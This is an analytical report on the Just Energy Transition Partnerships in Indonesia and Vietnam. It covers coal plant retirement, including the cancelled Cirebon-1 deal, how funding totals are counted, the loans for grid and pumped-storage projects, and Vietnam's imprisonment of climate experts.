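The government had not known how many captive plants there were. According to Climate Action Tracker, a technical group working on the plan, led by the International Energy Agency, discovered the problem when it examined the data. Captive coal plants with 13.74 gigawatts of capacity were already operating and companies planned another 20.48 gigawatts, according to a 2023 news report carried by World Energy. If companies built the planned plants, Indonesia could meet the original targets only by building solar plants, wind farms and transmission lines extremely fast over the next six years. The discovery was a benefit of the partnership, even though the immediate result was a weaker target.

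The government also wanted to protect its nickel industry. Indonesia banned exports of raw nickel ore in 2020 so that companies would refine it at home, and most of the smelters run on captive coal power. An official told reporters the authorities needed more time to work out how to protect the smelters. In The Jakarta Post's *Govt publishes JETP plan for review, skirts thorny captive power issue* (2023), another official called the exclusion temporary and hoped a study of captive plants would be ready in six months.

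Two years later, the secretariat's draft progress report for 2025 still had no binding plan to phase them out, according to *No clear plan to rein in coal*, a response by the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air. Captive coal capacity had grown from 5.5 gigawatts in 2019 to nearly 20 gigawatts. *Building credibility in Indonesia's energy transition* (Yustika and Iyer, 2026) points out that Indonesia's official list of "green" and transitional investments even allows finance for new captive coal plants if they process minerals needed for the energy transition.

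The draft also softened the plan for coal plants on the grid. The 2023 plan listed "early retirement" and managed phase-out as one of five investment areas. CREA (2025) noted in its Indonesian-language response that the draft replaced this with "repurposing". The draft showed no fall in the grid's coal capacity between 2025 and 2035, although by CREA's count at least 7.4 gigawatts would reach the end of a normal working life by 2035.

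Closing coal plants was never a large part of the budget. The 2023 plan put the investment needed by 2030 at $97.1 billion, mostly for renewable plants and transmission lines. Up to $2.4 billion of this was for closing coal plants early or making them run more flexibly, and at least $0.2 billion was for workers and communities. Accounts of the closure goal differ. Reuters gives it as 6.7 gigawatts by 2030, while Yustika and Iyer cite 1.7 gigawatts of early closures by 2040.

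### The deal to close Cirebon-1

The partnership's test case was Cirebon-1, a 660-megawatt coal plant on the coast of West Java. It opened in 2012 with a 30-year contract to sell its power to PLN, the state electricity company, until July 2042. The Japanese trading company Marubeni has the largest stake, and two South Korean companies and Indonesia's Indika Energy own the rest. The main lenders were the Japanese and South Korean governments' export banks, according to IFR's *Indonesia makes energy transition U-turn* (2025).

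The plan to close the plant came from the Asian Development Bank (ADB), whose largest shareholders are Japan and the United States. In 2021 the bank launched the Energy Transition Mechanism, which combines cheap public money with commercial loans to retire coal plants early. The donors endorsed the scheme in the joint statement, but it is funded separately, so the ADB could pay for a closure even if no JETP donor did.

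The ADB, PLN, the plant's owners and Indonesia's sovereign wealth fund signed a first memorandum in November 2022. Rappler's *Indonesia, ADB launch first coal power plant retirement deal* (2022) reported that a refinancing of $250 million to $300 million would retire the plant 10 to 15 years before the end of its useful life. That made the deal sound better than it was, because the bank assumed the plant could run for 40 to 50 years, while PLN had promised to buy its power for only 30.

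A second agreement, in December 2023, used the contract as the baseline instead. PLN's obligation to buy the plant's power would end in December 2035, six years and seven months before the contract expires. NS Energy's *ADB, Indonesia to retire 660MW coal plant almost 7 years early* reported that the agreement was conditional and non-binding, and that the parties aimed to complete the deal in the first half of 2024.

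The parties did not publish the full terms, but Early Warning System's *Cirebon Energy Transition Mechanism Pilot Project* outlines them in its summary of the bank's documents. The ADB would lend the plant's owners $125 million towards a total cost of $325 million. In exchange, the owners would accept the shorter contract, stop burning coal when it ended (unless they captured the emissions) and agree with the bank on what to do with the site. The deal was meant to leave the present value of the owners' dividends unchanged.

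A loan can achieve this because money is worth more the sooner it arrives. If the new loan is cheaper than the old debt, or lets the owners take some of their dividends early, the gain can make up for the dividends they lose after 2035. If the owners expected $100 million a year in dividends and discounted future income at 8% a year, the six and a half years of dividends they gave up would have been worth about $195 million at the end of 2023. The old lenders would get their money back, and the ADB would collect its repayments while the plant was still running.

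The calculation was less favourable for PLN and the government. PLN would stop paying for the plant's electricity after 2035 but would have to replace it. Mongabay reports that the plan included nearly $200 million of solar, wind and battery projects. If the new power cost more than coal, the government would probably have to cover the difference, because it subsidises electricity prices.

### From a missed deadline to cancellation

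The first half of 2024 passed without a deal. *Indonesia backpedals on retiring Cirebon coal power plant early* (Nangoy and Suroyo, 2025) reports that the authorities raised concerns that closing the plant might make electricity subsidies more expensive. The finance ministry later estimated that replacing the plant with renewables would cost $1.3 billion, mostly in subsidies.

Mongabay's *As Indonesia, US back away from climate goals, hopes fade* (2025) also lists officials' fear of legal consequences for losses to the state among the main obstacles to early closures. An official who lets PLN pay to end a contract, or buy more expensive power, has to consider that a prosecutor might later treat the decision as causing such a loss.

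The government gave mixed signals for most of 2025. Hashim Djojohadikusumo, the president's climate envoy, called closing coal plants "economic suicide". Yet Eco-Business' *Indonesia's first early coal retirement raises concerns over labour rights* reported that the energy minister, Bahlil Lahadalia, was still saying early that year that Cirebon-1 would be offline by 2035.

In early December the trade publication Petromindo reported that PLN had cancelled the plan, while PLN said it was "under review", according to The Jakarta Post's *Govt backtracks on early retirement of Cirebon-1 coal plant* (2025). On 5 December Airlangga Hartarto, the coordinating minister for economic affairs, confirmed the cancellation at a press conference with the donors' representatives beside him. He said that the plant had many years left and used "supercritical" technology, which burns coal more efficiently than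 older designs, and that closing an older, dirtier plant would do more good.

His argument is reasonable, but it doesn't explain the change of mind, because the government already knew the plant's age and technology when it chose Cirebon-1 in 2022. PLN's reasons were the penalties for ending the contract and the price of replacing the power, according to Purba (2025) in *Airlangga confirms Cirebon-1 early retirement canceled, ADB funds to be shifted*, a report for Petromindo.

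The estimates of that cost had grown enormously in three years, partly because they covered different things.

| Who made the estimate | What it covers | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| ADB officials, November 2022 | Refinancing the plant | $250–300 million |
| ADB project documents | The whole transaction | $325 million |
| Finance ministry, 2025 | Replacing the plant with renewables, mostly subsidies | $1.3 billion |
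| Head of the JETP secretariat, November 2025 | Retiring the plant | About $1.3 billion |
| PLN, December 2025 | Compensation to the owners | 60 trillion rupiah ($3.8 billion) |
| PLN, December 2025 | Total with solar plants and batteries | 130 trillion rupiah (about $8.2 billion) |

The 2023 plan allowed up to $2.4 billion for all coal closures and retrofits by 2030. That would be enough to close about seven plants like Cirebon-1 at the ADB's price, but not enough to cover the compensation for one at PLN's price.

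PLN's figure is probably too high. It appears to cover closing the plant five years early, which works out to about $760 million a year. A 660-megawatt plant running at full power all year would produce about 5.8 billion kilowatt-hours, so PLN would be paying about 13 cents for each kilowatt-hour it did not receive, more than coal power normally costs in Indonesia. PLN also assumed that it would need at least 3,600 megawatts of solar power, with batteries, to replace the lost capacity, although Java has had more power than it needs for years.

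The ADB's figure probably understated what closure would cost the country, because it left out most of the cost of new supply. A banker who works on sustainable finance told IFR that the plan had looked unworkable for about two years, because someone had to finance the new renewable plant as well as fully compensate the old investors. Another said that green investors disliked the scheme because part of their money would help pay off a coal plant's debts.

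A similar deal succeeded in the Philippines. In 2022 the energy company ACEN raised about $295 million from local banks and investors to retire a 246-megawatt coal plant by 2040, halving its expected life. ACEN put part of the proceeds into renewable energy. But the closure was 18 years away, so the future income the investors gave up was worth little in 2022.

Indonesian policy also made closure more expensive than it had to be. Coal miners must sell to domestic power plants at fixed prices below the market rate, so renewable plants compete against cheap coal. Tata Mustasya, who runs the campaign group SUSTAIN, told Mongabay that a carbon tax would reduce the coal plants' value and therefore the cost of buying them out. Parliament approved the legal basis for such a tax in 2021, but the government has repeatedly postponed collecting it. Mustasya described a deadlock in which Indonesia waits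 for foreign money while the donors wait for Indonesia to contribute.

The case for closing coal plants looks stronger when it includes health. The Institute for Essential Services Reform (IESR), a Jakarta think tank that favours a faster transition, estimated in 2022 that retiring PLN's coal plants in line with the Paris Agreement would cost $27.5 billion by 2050 but save $61.3 billion in coal subsidies and public health costs. However, PLN would not receive most of those savings.

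*Indonesia coal plant closure U-turn sows energy transition doubts* (AFP, 2026) reports that villagers near the plant say its wastewater drove away the fish and mussels they lived on. The owners deny this. CREA linked the plant's air pollution to more than 400 deaths a year. A security guard at the plant was less eager for it to close because his wages support his wife and children.

### The search for another plant

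Airlangga said that the ADB's money would go to an older coal plant on Java and that PLN was drawing up a list of candidates. There is no sign that the parties have agreed on one. AFP named no substitute in February 2026, and neither did Airlangga when he described the partnership's progress that August. Daley and Lawrie found that the programme had closed no plant by June 2026, and that still appears to be the case.

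An older plant that PLN owns would be simpler to close, since it would have no foreign owners to compensate. But it would also have fewer years left to run, so closing it early would prevent fewer emissions. "Only a few will be in the sweet spot," the first banker told IFR. PLN has said that it prefers a "phase-down", in which private plants stop when their contracts end, so their owners need no compensation for closing early.

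A lack of money may not be the main obstacle to closing a single plant. In Reuters' *Indonesia coal power phase-out plan at risk due to stalled international funding* (2025), the head of the JETP secretariat, Paul Butarbutar, said that the ADB scheme had about $2.56 billion available and that Cirebon-1 would need half of it. But he said of the wider programme, "We have not seen any commitment from anyone to finance the coal phase-out." He said Indonesia would have to reconsider whether a phase-out was the best option if nobody came forward, and that the US withdrawal had nothing to do with the problem.

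### A secretariat without authority

Butarbutar's office was meant to turn the agreement into projects but had little power to do so. *The world's largest climate finance deal was built to flounder* (Sud, 2026) reports that the secretariat had no dedicated funding to hire a proper team and needed the donors to approve its plans. Sud, who studies the politics of development at Oxford, also notes that international bodies ran the working groups that did much of the planning. The World Bank led the group on policy, the ADB the one on finance and the UN Development Programme the one on a just transition.

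The secretariat had some institutional support from the ADB, funded by Japan, but this left an office with an Indonesian head dependent on a foreign lender for its running costs. It also had very little authority within Indonesia. The investment plan has no legal force, and the energy ministry and PLN use their own plans to decide what the country builds.

These plans don't match. The secretariat chose more than 400 priority projects, but a developer still needs PLN to include a project in its business plan and sign a contract for the power. *Canceled Cirebon-1 shutdown raises questions for JETP* (Karyza, 2025) reports that Fabby Tumiwa, the director of IESR, partly blames the late release of PLN's 2025–2034 plan for delays to $5.5–6.2 billion of JETP projects. The national electricity plan includes more than 20 gigawatts of additional fossil-fuel capacity. *Indonesia's Just Energy Transition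 Partnership (JETP)*, a review of the first two years by the American energy think tank RMI, found that the secretariat, the ministry and PLN coordinated poorly and that planning overstated demand.

PLN signed long contracts for new coal plants on Java, but demand grew more slowly than it had expected. Many of these contracts are take-or-pay, which means PLN must pay even for power it doesn't use, so it saves little by switching to cheap solar power. It therefore has good reason to delay renewable projects, even when donors offer cheap loans to build them.

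The same problem is behind a criticism Daley and Lawrie heard from interviewees, that Indonesia would have to "pay twice", first to shut coal plants and then for electricity from whatever replaces them. Trade unions add that customers would end up with higher bills. The criticism is partly right, since closing a plant early involves both costs. But the country also stops buying coal for the plant, and PLN already pays for capacity it doesn't use, so keeping every plant open costs money too. The criticism is stronger because the money is mostly loans, which Indonesia has to repay whether or not the new system is cheaper. Daley and Lawrie also argue that the model weakens the state companies that a transition needs.

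Bhima Yudhistira Adhinegara, director of the Jakarta think tank CELIOS, told AFP that the partnership was in "deadlock", partly because several donors run competing schemes. He gave the example of Japan's Asia Zero Emission Community, which promotes lower-carbon energy and includes Indonesia, other Asian countries and Australia. It is more accepting of existing coal plants than the JETP was meant to be, since Japan supports burning ammonia alongside coal to reduce their emissions. That makes it an attractive alternative for an Indonesian government that wants to keep young plants running.

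However, "rival" is too strong a word for the Asia Zero Emission Community, because Japan has helped to lead the JETP from the start and pays for its secretariat. Japan's interests in Cirebon-1 conflicted, since a Japanese company was the largest owner and a Japanese state bank was a main lender, while the Japanese government was encouraging the plant to close. The evidence that the Community has taken money or attention from the JETP is thin and rests largely on Bhima's judgement.

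### What the totals measure

Indonesian officials have announced rising totals for the money, and news reports have described them with verbs that mean quite different things.

| Date | Amount | Verb | What it includes |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $1.1 billion | secured | Nine loan or equity deals and 45 grants |
| September 2025 | $2.85 billion | approved | Nine loan or equity deals, no grants |
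| November 2025 | $3.1 billion | mobilised, distributed, approved | Loans, equity and grants |
| February 2026 | $3.4 billion | made available | Not stated |
| August 2026 | $3.93 billion | utilised | Not stated |

Airlangga gave the first figure in S&P Global's *Indonesia's Just Energy Transition Partnership to continue despite US withdrawal* (2025), referring to funding commitments. Daley and Lawrie later described the same amount as "disbursed", or paid out, which is unlikely. S&P Global reported that less than two months before Airlangga spoke, Hashim had called the partnership a failure because it had not disbursed a single dollar. He was exaggerating, since some grants were already funding consultants and studies, but lenders had evidently not started paying out large loans.

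Some of the rise to $2.85 billion may come from a change in what officials counted, since the number of loan and equity deals was nine in both March and September.

The next rise, to $3.1 billion, comes mostly from adding the grants. Energy Hub (2026), a German-Indonesian information service, divides the total into $870.2 million for five programmes, $2 billion for four projects and $206.6 million for 44 grants. Without the grants, the total is $2.87 billion, almost the same as in September. Nangoy and Suroyo reported that the partnership had "distributed" the $3.1 billion, and VOI's *Airlangga Reveals Indonesia's JETP Funding Commitment To Increase To 21.4 Billion* described it as "mobilised", but Yustika and Iyer's word, "approved", fits the breakdown best.

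The latest total is from August 2026, when Airlangga said that Indonesia had "utilized" $3.93 billion. Investortrust's *Why Bottlenecks and Fiscal Realism Are Slowing a Landmark $21.4 Billion Clean* took this to mean that the government had drawn the money down. If so, lenders had paid out more by August than they had approved by the previous November. More likely, Airlangga was still counting approvals, and the amount paid is lower. Nobody outside the government can easily check because, as Daley and Lawrie complain, the partnership has no consolidated accounts.

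The size of the pledge is also uncertain. Airlangga uses $21.4 billion, made up of $11.4 billion in public money and the $10 billion GFANZ half. The Jakarta Post's editorial *JETP waits for takeoff* (2025) put the total at $21.6 billion, and AFP reported $21.8 billion in February 2026. But Germany's government told Reuters in November 2025 that donors had committed $19.53 billion of the original $20 billion. Exchange rates may explain some of these differences, since several donors pledge in euros or yen. By Airlangga's figures, Indonesia had used about 18% of the total after almost four years.

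Grants have moved much faster than loans, as they did in South Africa. By January 2026, donors had approved about 70% of the $295 million in grants on offer. But the grants on offer were only 2.6% of the public pledge, according to Yustika and Iyer. Daley and Lawrie apply the same percentage to the whole $21.4 billion, which makes the grants look almost twice as large as they are.

### Where the approved money went

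The largest items in the $2.85 billion of approved finance have little to do with power plants. According to The Jakarta Post's editorial, about $1 billion was for a new east-west metro line in Jakarta and $764.5 million was for the north-south line, together about 62% of the total. Both lines were already part of the city's plans, and the money for the north-south line dates from 2022, the year the leaders signed the agreement.

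An electric metro reduces traffic and pollution, and Fabby told Karyza he could see why the partnership would include one. But he said the real goal should be to power it with renewable electricity. Coal still generates nearly 70% of Indonesia's power, so for now the trains will run mainly on electricity from coal.

The rest includes loans to PLN and to the government's budget, and financing for a geothermal plant at Muara Laboh in West Sumatra that is due to start in 2027. Some of it is older money relabelled as JETP finance. Sud found that a German contribution to the ADB's coal scheme had been agreed separately before donors credited it to the JETP. Germany's list of JETP grants includes this €30 million contribution.

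Indonesia's government and the donors say the slow part is over. The secretariat's 2025 draft described the partnership as "gaining momentum", according to Carbon Pulse's *JETP Indonesia "gaining momentum", report says, as focus shifts to energy efficiency* (2025). Germany says the implementation phase began in 2025, and in November of that year it said more than $6 billion was in progress. The projects under discussion are a floating solar plant at Saguling in West Java, a wind farm in South Sumatra and transmission lines in Sulawesi, all closer to the agreement's purpose than the metro lines.

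Germany's own contribution partly supports this account. By January 2026 it had approved or prepared about €564 million in loans and was working on another €2.1 billion, mainly for the Sulawesi grid and for pumped-storage plants, which store electricity by pumping water uphill. Britain has also made a $1 billion guarantee available through the World Bank. But the wider list of loans and investments in process shrank from 22 in September 2025 to 20 in January, without a matching rise in approvals.

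Germany's development minister, Reem Alabali Radovan, visited Jakarta in August 2026 with a delegation of energy companies. She said the investments would protect the climate, create jobs in Indonesia and bring "new opportunities for German companies", according to Antara News' *Germany reaffirms support for Indonesia's energy transition* (2026). During her visit, Airlangga said the main remaining difficulty was power purchase agreements. More foreign money will not solve that problem, because PLN has to decide what to buy and at what price.

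The pace has improved but is still far too slow to meet the original deadline. Between November 2025 and August 2026, the official total grew by about $830 million. At that rate, the remaining $17.5 billion would take about sixteen years, but the original three-to-five-year period ends in November 2027. A few large approvals, especially for the grid, could raise the pace quickly. In November 2025 the ADB approved the first phase of a programme for solar, wind and transmission, worth $1.6 billion including other lenders' contributions, according to ADB's *Accelerating Indonesia's Clean Energy Transition*.

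More money followed in late 2026, though it is unclear how much counts towards the JETP. On 19 November, Britain and Indonesia signed a grid programme consisting mainly of feasibility studies, training and computer modelling, as Antara News' *Indonesia, UK sign grid program to support clean energy transition* (2026) reported. Four days later, the ADB approved $500 million for a second round of energy reforms, according to Xinhua's *Indonesia secures ADB support for industrial decarbonization, green investment* (2026). Germany counts its own loans to the same reform programme as JETP money. The first round covered the power sector, and the second adds mineral processing and industrial emissions, which could bring the nickel smelters back into the discussion.

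## Vietnam: loans for the grid and limits on public criticism

Vietnam signed its agreement in December 2022, a month after Indonesia. The donors promised to mobilise $7.75 billion of public money over three to five years, on better terms than Vietnam could get in capital markets. GFANZ banks were to raise the same amount. In return, the government accepted three targets for 2030, all dependent on foreign support. It relaxed two of them in March 2026.

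| Target for 2030 | Plans before the agreement | December 2022 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak power-sector emissions | 240 million tonnes, by 2035 | 170 million tonnes | 170 million tonnes, applied "flexibly" |
| Peak coal capacity | 37 gigawatts | 30.2 gigawatts | 30.2 to 31.055 gigawatts |
| Renewables | 36% of electricity generated | At least 47% of electricity generated | About 47% of installed capacity |

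The 2022 targets are in the political declaration, which the UK government published on the day of the signing, and the new ones are in the Vietnamese Prime Minister's *Decision No. 458/QD-TTg* (2026).

The coal target never required Vietnam to close a plant. The country had 27.7 gigawatts of coal capacity in 2025, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Viet Nam*, so even the original limit left room for about two large new plants. The government also agreed to negotiate closing old, inefficient plants, but it set no number or date.

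The original target of 47% renewable electricity would be hard to meet, even though it counted hydropower and renewables already supplied about 45% of Vietnam's electricity in 2025. The government expects consumption to grow by at least 74% by 2030, and most of the suitable rivers already have dams. If hydropower output stayed the same, wind and solar would have to produce more than three times as much as in 2025 to reach the target.

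### The JETP plan and the national power plan

Prime Minister Pham Minh Chinh launched Vietnam's investment plan, the Resource Mobilisation Plan, at the UN climate conference in Dubai in December 2023. The plan is 200 pages long (Heinrich Böll Foundation, 2024) and covers priority projects, the reforms needed to attract investors and the money on offer. Vietnam and the donors are supposed to update it regularly. *Launch of the Resource Mobilisation Plan for the Just Energy Transition Partnership* (2023), from the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS), puts the public offer at $8.08 billion, slightly more than in the declaration.

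Vietnam Briefing's *Vietnam's JETP Resource Mobilization Plan Unpacked* breaks that sum down by donor. Grants came to $322 million, or 4%. More than half, $4.23 billion, was commercial loans, which seems inconsistent with the promise of better terms than the market's. The American share was $1.05 billion, so the US withdrawal in 2025 cut the public offer to about $7 billion. The remaining donors proposed another $420 million that August, which would not quite restore the original $7.75 billion.

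Vietnam's government decides what to build through its national power plan, PDP8, rather than through the Resource Mobilisation Plan. It adopted PDP8 in 2023 and revised it in April 2025. The revised plan assumes economic growth of about 10% a year and calls for $136 billion of investment in power plants and transmission. It aims for 46 to 73 gigawatts of solar power by 2030, up from 19 in 2025, and brings back nuclear power, which Vietnam had abandoned in 2016. It also allows for 31,055 megawatts of coal, according to The Investor's *Insights into Vietnam's decision on implementation plan for revised PDP VIII*.

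The revised power plan conflicts with the JETP. It projects emissions of 197 to 199 million tonnes from electricity in 2030, but also repeats the JETP limit of 170 million. In March 2026, the government settled the conflict over coal by raising the JETP's coal limit to match the power plan.

The change to the renewables target is larger. Capacity is the most a plant can produce at any moment, and solar panels and wind turbines produce well below that for much of the year. In 2025 they made up almost 30% of Vietnam's capacity but produced only 15% of its electricity. Coal plants made up 32% of capacity and produced nearly 48%. Vietnam could therefore meet a 47% capacity target while getting much less than 47% of its electricity from renewables.

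The March decision rules out new coal plants and requires plants more than 40 years old to close if they cannot switch fuel, but both rules apply only after 2030. *Viet Nam updates plan for the JETP Declaration* (2026), from Vietnam's Ministry of Agriculture and Environment, opens with the closure rule but gives no date for it. The closure rule will affect few plants for a long time. Coal supplied only 17% of a much smaller electricity system in 2010, so most of the plants must have been built since then and will not turn 40 until after 2050.

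In July 2026, Vietnam had 28.4 gigawatts of coal capacity running and 2.7 under construction, together just over the new ceiling. Companies had announced another 3.2 gigawatts and were seeking permits for about 2 more. If they built everything, the total would be about 36 gigawatts, close to the 37 that Vietnam had planned before the partnership. They probably won't, since investors shelved 60 gigawatts of Vietnamese coal projects between 2010 and 2025. But imported gas, which the government had counted on as the alternative, has become less reliable since the Strait of Hormuz closed. As of that month, Vietnam had met only 7.3% of its target for plants that burn imported gas.

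### Why the first loan took more than two years

The donors signed the first project loan under the partnership in May 2025, 29 months after the declaration. One reason for the delay was Vietnam's caution about foreign debt. The Energy Transition Partnership's *Policy brief on Review of financing the JETP RMP in Vietnam* (2023) pointed out that a government guarantee lowers the interest rate on a loan. But a guarantee also leaves the government liable, and Vietnam keeps its public and foreign debt within fixed limits. Its negotiators had those limits written into the declaration twice.

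The government therefore prefers companies to borrow in their own names. Under the March 2026 decision, companies can take money from the donors and GFANZ without a government guarantee. But in Vietnam Briefing's breakdown, $2.19 billion of the donors' concessional loans were "sovereign", meaning the government would borrow the money or guarantee it. Only $528 million was for borrowers without that backing, and nearly all of it came from France, which also made the first loan.

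Another problem was the most obvious borrower, the state electricity company EVN. Its difficulties result partly from Vietnam's success with solar power. The government offered generous fixed prices for solar electricity, and developers added 11.7 gigawatts between 2019 and 2020. LSE's *Lessons from attracting international capital for renewables in Vietnam* (2026) notes that this growth exceeded the government's expectations. The transmission lines could not carry all the new power, and in 2022 the national grid operator announced a pause in new renewable capacity.

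EVN has since paid some producers late and tried to lower prices after the fact. According to Climate Action Tracker, uncertainty over the fixed prices threatens more than 170 solar and wind projects worth about $13 billion. EVN has proposed a retroactive cut of 43% for these projects. The cut seems at least as likely to weaken investors' confidence as to strengthen it, although Climate Action Tracker describes it as a confidence-building measure. Foreign banks have good reason to hesitate before lending to a wind farm that depends on a contract with EVN, which makes the private half of the package harder to raise.

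Vietnam's rules for aid loans also slowed the partnership. Loans that donors count as official development assistance have to pass through several ministries. The government eased the rules with a decree in September 2025. The National Assembly then revised the public debt law to simplify the procedures, delegate more decisions and open aid loans to state-owned companies. The Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank lists the revised law among the reforms in its *Vietnam Green Growth and Just Energy Transition* programme and expects it to speed up the JETP. Donors had already signed the first two loans by then, so the reforms may help later projects.

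Responsibility within the government was also divided among four ministries, each leading one of the partnership's working groups, until the government put the secretariat under the Ministry of Industry and Trade. That ministry introduced a screening process and a website for submitting projects, and the list of eligible projects grew from 24 in July 2025 to 44 that October.

By July 2026 there were 50 projects, needing more than $11 billion. In Vietnam Investment Review's *Bankability remains hurdle for Vietnam's JETP projects* (2026), an adviser at the UN Development Programme, which supports the secretariat, put the number at 48 and said that few had secured financing. Donors had helped to arrange loans for three.

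### The first three projects

| Project | Lenders | Amount | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission lines and substations near Ho Chi Minh City | AFD (France) | €67 million | Signed May 2025; €13.71 million paid for one substation |
| Tri An hydropower extension, 200 megawatts | KfW (Germany) | €65 million | Signed June 2025; no reported payment |
| Bac Ai pumped storage, 1,200 megawatts | AFD and Proparco (France), KfW, CDP (Italy), the European Investment Bank (EIB), JICA (Japan) | About €480 million | €152–230 million signed; no reported payment |

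The French and Vietnamese presidents watched the signing of the transmission loan during a visit that the EU and Britain welcomed in EEAS's *EU and UK welcome Viet Nam JETP progress* (2025). The loan went to EVNNPT, the part of EVN that runs the high-voltage grid, and was the company's first without government backing. According to EVN, it pays for two new substations and the lines that connect them in two of the south's fastest-growing provinces.

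One of these substations, Binh Duong 1, is the first project Vietnam has completed under the partnership. EVN's *French Embassy and AFD delegation visit Binh Duong 1 500kV Substation* (2026) reports that AFD lent €14.12 million for it, about 70% of the cost, and had paid out almost all of the loan by July 2026. But EVNNPT had started building in January 2024, sixteen months before it signed the loan, so the partnership did not cause the substation to be built, although the loan may have freed EVNNPT's own money for other lines.

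The Tri An loan funds additional turbines at an existing dam northeast of Ho Chi Minh City. EEAS's *Viet Nam promotes the Just Energy Transition Projects* puts the loan at €65 million, roughly $76 million. Three months later, EEAS's *High-level JETP meeting takes place* (2025) put it at $93 million without explaining the difference. The euro figure is probably right, since it appears in the signing announcement and is close to Climate Action Tracker's $79 million.

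Bac Ai, in Khanh Hoa province on the south-central coast, is by far the largest of the three. EVN began construction in February 2025. In May it signed a memorandum with AFD, which coordinates the six lenders, and by July they had agreed terms for up to €480 million. The EU added €10 million for technical help. In October the EIB announced the European part of the finance in *EU reinforces support for Vietnam's just energy transition with €430 million package* (2025), before EVN had signed any of the loans.

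EVN (2025) reported the first signature on 26 December, for a €76 million loan from AFD. In March 2026, EVN (2026) announced two French loans of €76 million each, from AFD and its private-sector arm, Proparco. The AFD loan is most likely the one from December, which would make the total €152 million.

The EU's count was higher, with EEAS's *Global Gateway* putting the loans signed by March at €230 million. The €78 million difference is close to the €80 million that the EIB proposed to lend for what appears to be the same project, so the EIB may also have signed by then. Even on the higher count, more than half of the €480 million was still unsigned.

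EVN was still meeting the lenders on 14 July 2026 to discuss the remaining signatures and the conditions for payment (EVN 2026). There is no sign that any of them had paid out money for Bac Ai by late 2026. Across all three projects, donors had signed agreements worth between €284 million and €362 million, and the only payment on record was the €13.71 million for the substation. The donors' five-year period ends in December 2027, and under Vietnam's March decision, officials are to ask for more help after that date.

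Other projects are smaller or at an earlier stage. The European Commission's *Vietnam Just Energy Transition Partnership* lists a 48-megawatt extension of a wind farm off Tra Vinh, with a tender due in mid-2025. Lenders have also got around EVN's finances and the guarantee problem by lending to Vietnamese private banks. In March 2026 the EIB announced €200 million for Techcombank to lend to private businesses, partly for solar and wind power. In September a group led by Japan's state-owned JBIC lent VPBank $27 million for one of EVNNPT's lines, according to Viet Nam News' *VPBank signs US$27 million loan agreement with JBIC* (2026). It is unclear whether the Japanese loan counts towards the partnership.

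### What pumped storage does

A pumped-storage plant has two reservoirs at different heights. When the grid has surplus electricity, the plant uses it to pump water to the higher reservoir. When demand peaks, the plant releases the water back down through turbines to generate electricity. This cycle typically loses a fifth to a quarter of the energy. If Bac Ai ran at its full 1,200 megawatts for five hours, it would produce 6,000 megawatt-hours, and at 75% efficiency it would have used 8,000 megawatt-hours to pump the water.

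The loss can be worth it in a country like Vietnam, where solar output peaks around midday and demand stays high after dark. Without storage, the grid operator has to reject some of the midday power and run other plants in the evening. Bac Ai would shift part of the surplus to the evening. The new lines near Ho Chi Minh City should also help the grid absorb more solar and wind power, while the Tri An extension will let an existing dam release more water at peak times without increasing the river's total flow. All three projects address a weakness in the power system, as solar construction has almost stopped since the boom, mainly for lack of grid capacity and storage.

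However, none of these projects closes a coal plant, and the published terms don't require EVN to retire one. With demand growing this quickly, extra clean electricity is more likely to supply new customers than to replace existing coal plants. Bac Ai may even run partly on coal power at first, because its pumps will use whatever electricity is on the grid during quiet hours, and coal supplies almost half of that. AFD's director in Vietnam said the plant would make every kilowatt of green electricity available when demand peaks, but the benefit to the climate depends on Vietnam building many more solar and wind farms by the time the plant is finished in May 2031.

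Lenders probably had more success with these projects than they would have had with coal plant closures, because the projects suit everyone involved. EVN gets equipment it needs, the lenders get assets with a clear purpose, and nobody has to compensate a coal plant's owners. Vietnam has its own plans to stop two coal plants by 2030 (The Investor, *Vietnam plans to stop 2 coal-fired power plants by 2030*), but none of the three JETP loans pays for that.

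### The arrests

While Vietnam and the donors were negotiating the partnership and writing its plan, Vietnam was imprisoning some of the people best placed to comment on it. *The Missing “Just” in Vietnam’s Just Energy Transition Partnership* (2024) reports that the authorities arrested and imprisoned six climate leaders and experts. International Rivers, an environmental and human rights group based in California, wrote the report with the Vietnam Climate Defenders Coalition.

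Police arrested Dang Dinh Bach, an environmental lawyer, in June 2021, before the negotiations began. In June 2022, six months before the signing, a court sentenced Nguy Thi Khanh, the founder of a think tank that argued for less coal in the national power plan. Police detained Hoang Thi Minh Hong, who ran an environmental campaign group, in May 2023. That September they arrested Ngo Thi To Nhien, the director of an energy think tank working on the transition. The donors endorsed the Resource Mobilisation Plan less than three months later.

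The government says it prosecuted these people for ordinary crimes, not for their views on the environment. It charged Bach, Khanh and Hong with tax evasion, and brought the same charge against the two others, Mai Phan Loi and Bach Hung Duong, who ran a media organisation. Bach received five years in prison, Hong three and Khanh two. The authorities accused Nhien of appropriating documents belonging to an agency or organisation, and a court sentenced her to three and a half years.

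Six people from this small field went to prison in about three years, which is hard to explain as coincidence. Any one of the tax cases could be non-political on its own, since Vietnam's tax rules for non-profit groups that receive foreign money are complicated and some of the defendants may have broken them. In 2023 the UN Working Group on Arbitrary Detention concluded that Bach's detention was arbitrary. Nhien's case is the most troubling for the partnership, because anyone who studies a power grid needs information from the state company that runs it, and her conviction makes seeking that information dangerous.

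Critics have tied the cases directly to the JETP. Guneet Kaur, who coordinates the Climate Defenders Coalition, told The Japan Times (2024) that they were "part of a pattern". In The Diplomat's *Vietnam's Just Energy Transition* (2025), she called them a crackdown on transparency, accountability and public participation in the partnership. Both articles rely on the same campaigner, so they are not independent evidence of a motive. The practical effect is easier to establish, because the arrests gave Vietnamese analysts who thought the power plan contained too much coal good reason to keep quiet.

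### What the donors asked for

In the declaration's preamble, Vietnam and the donors noted that a just transition requires regular consultation, "including with media, NGOs and other stakeholders", to secure "a broad social consensus". On consultation, they resolved only that Vietnam would engage with "relevant organisations and stakeholders" to help those most affected. Global Witness' *Vietnam lands Just Energy Transition Partnership* objected that the declaration did not adequately require the government to respect the rights of environmental defenders.

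The criticism is fair, although stronger wording might have made little difference in an agreement that neither side can enforce. The donors had more influence over the money, and there is no public sign that any of them withheld a loan because of the arrests. When they endorsed the plan in December 2023, they called it "vital" that civil society take an active part at every stage, and the German chancellor, Olaf Scholz, said he looked forward to working with civil society. But neither the joint statement nor the accompanying comments from nine leaders mentioned anyone in prison.

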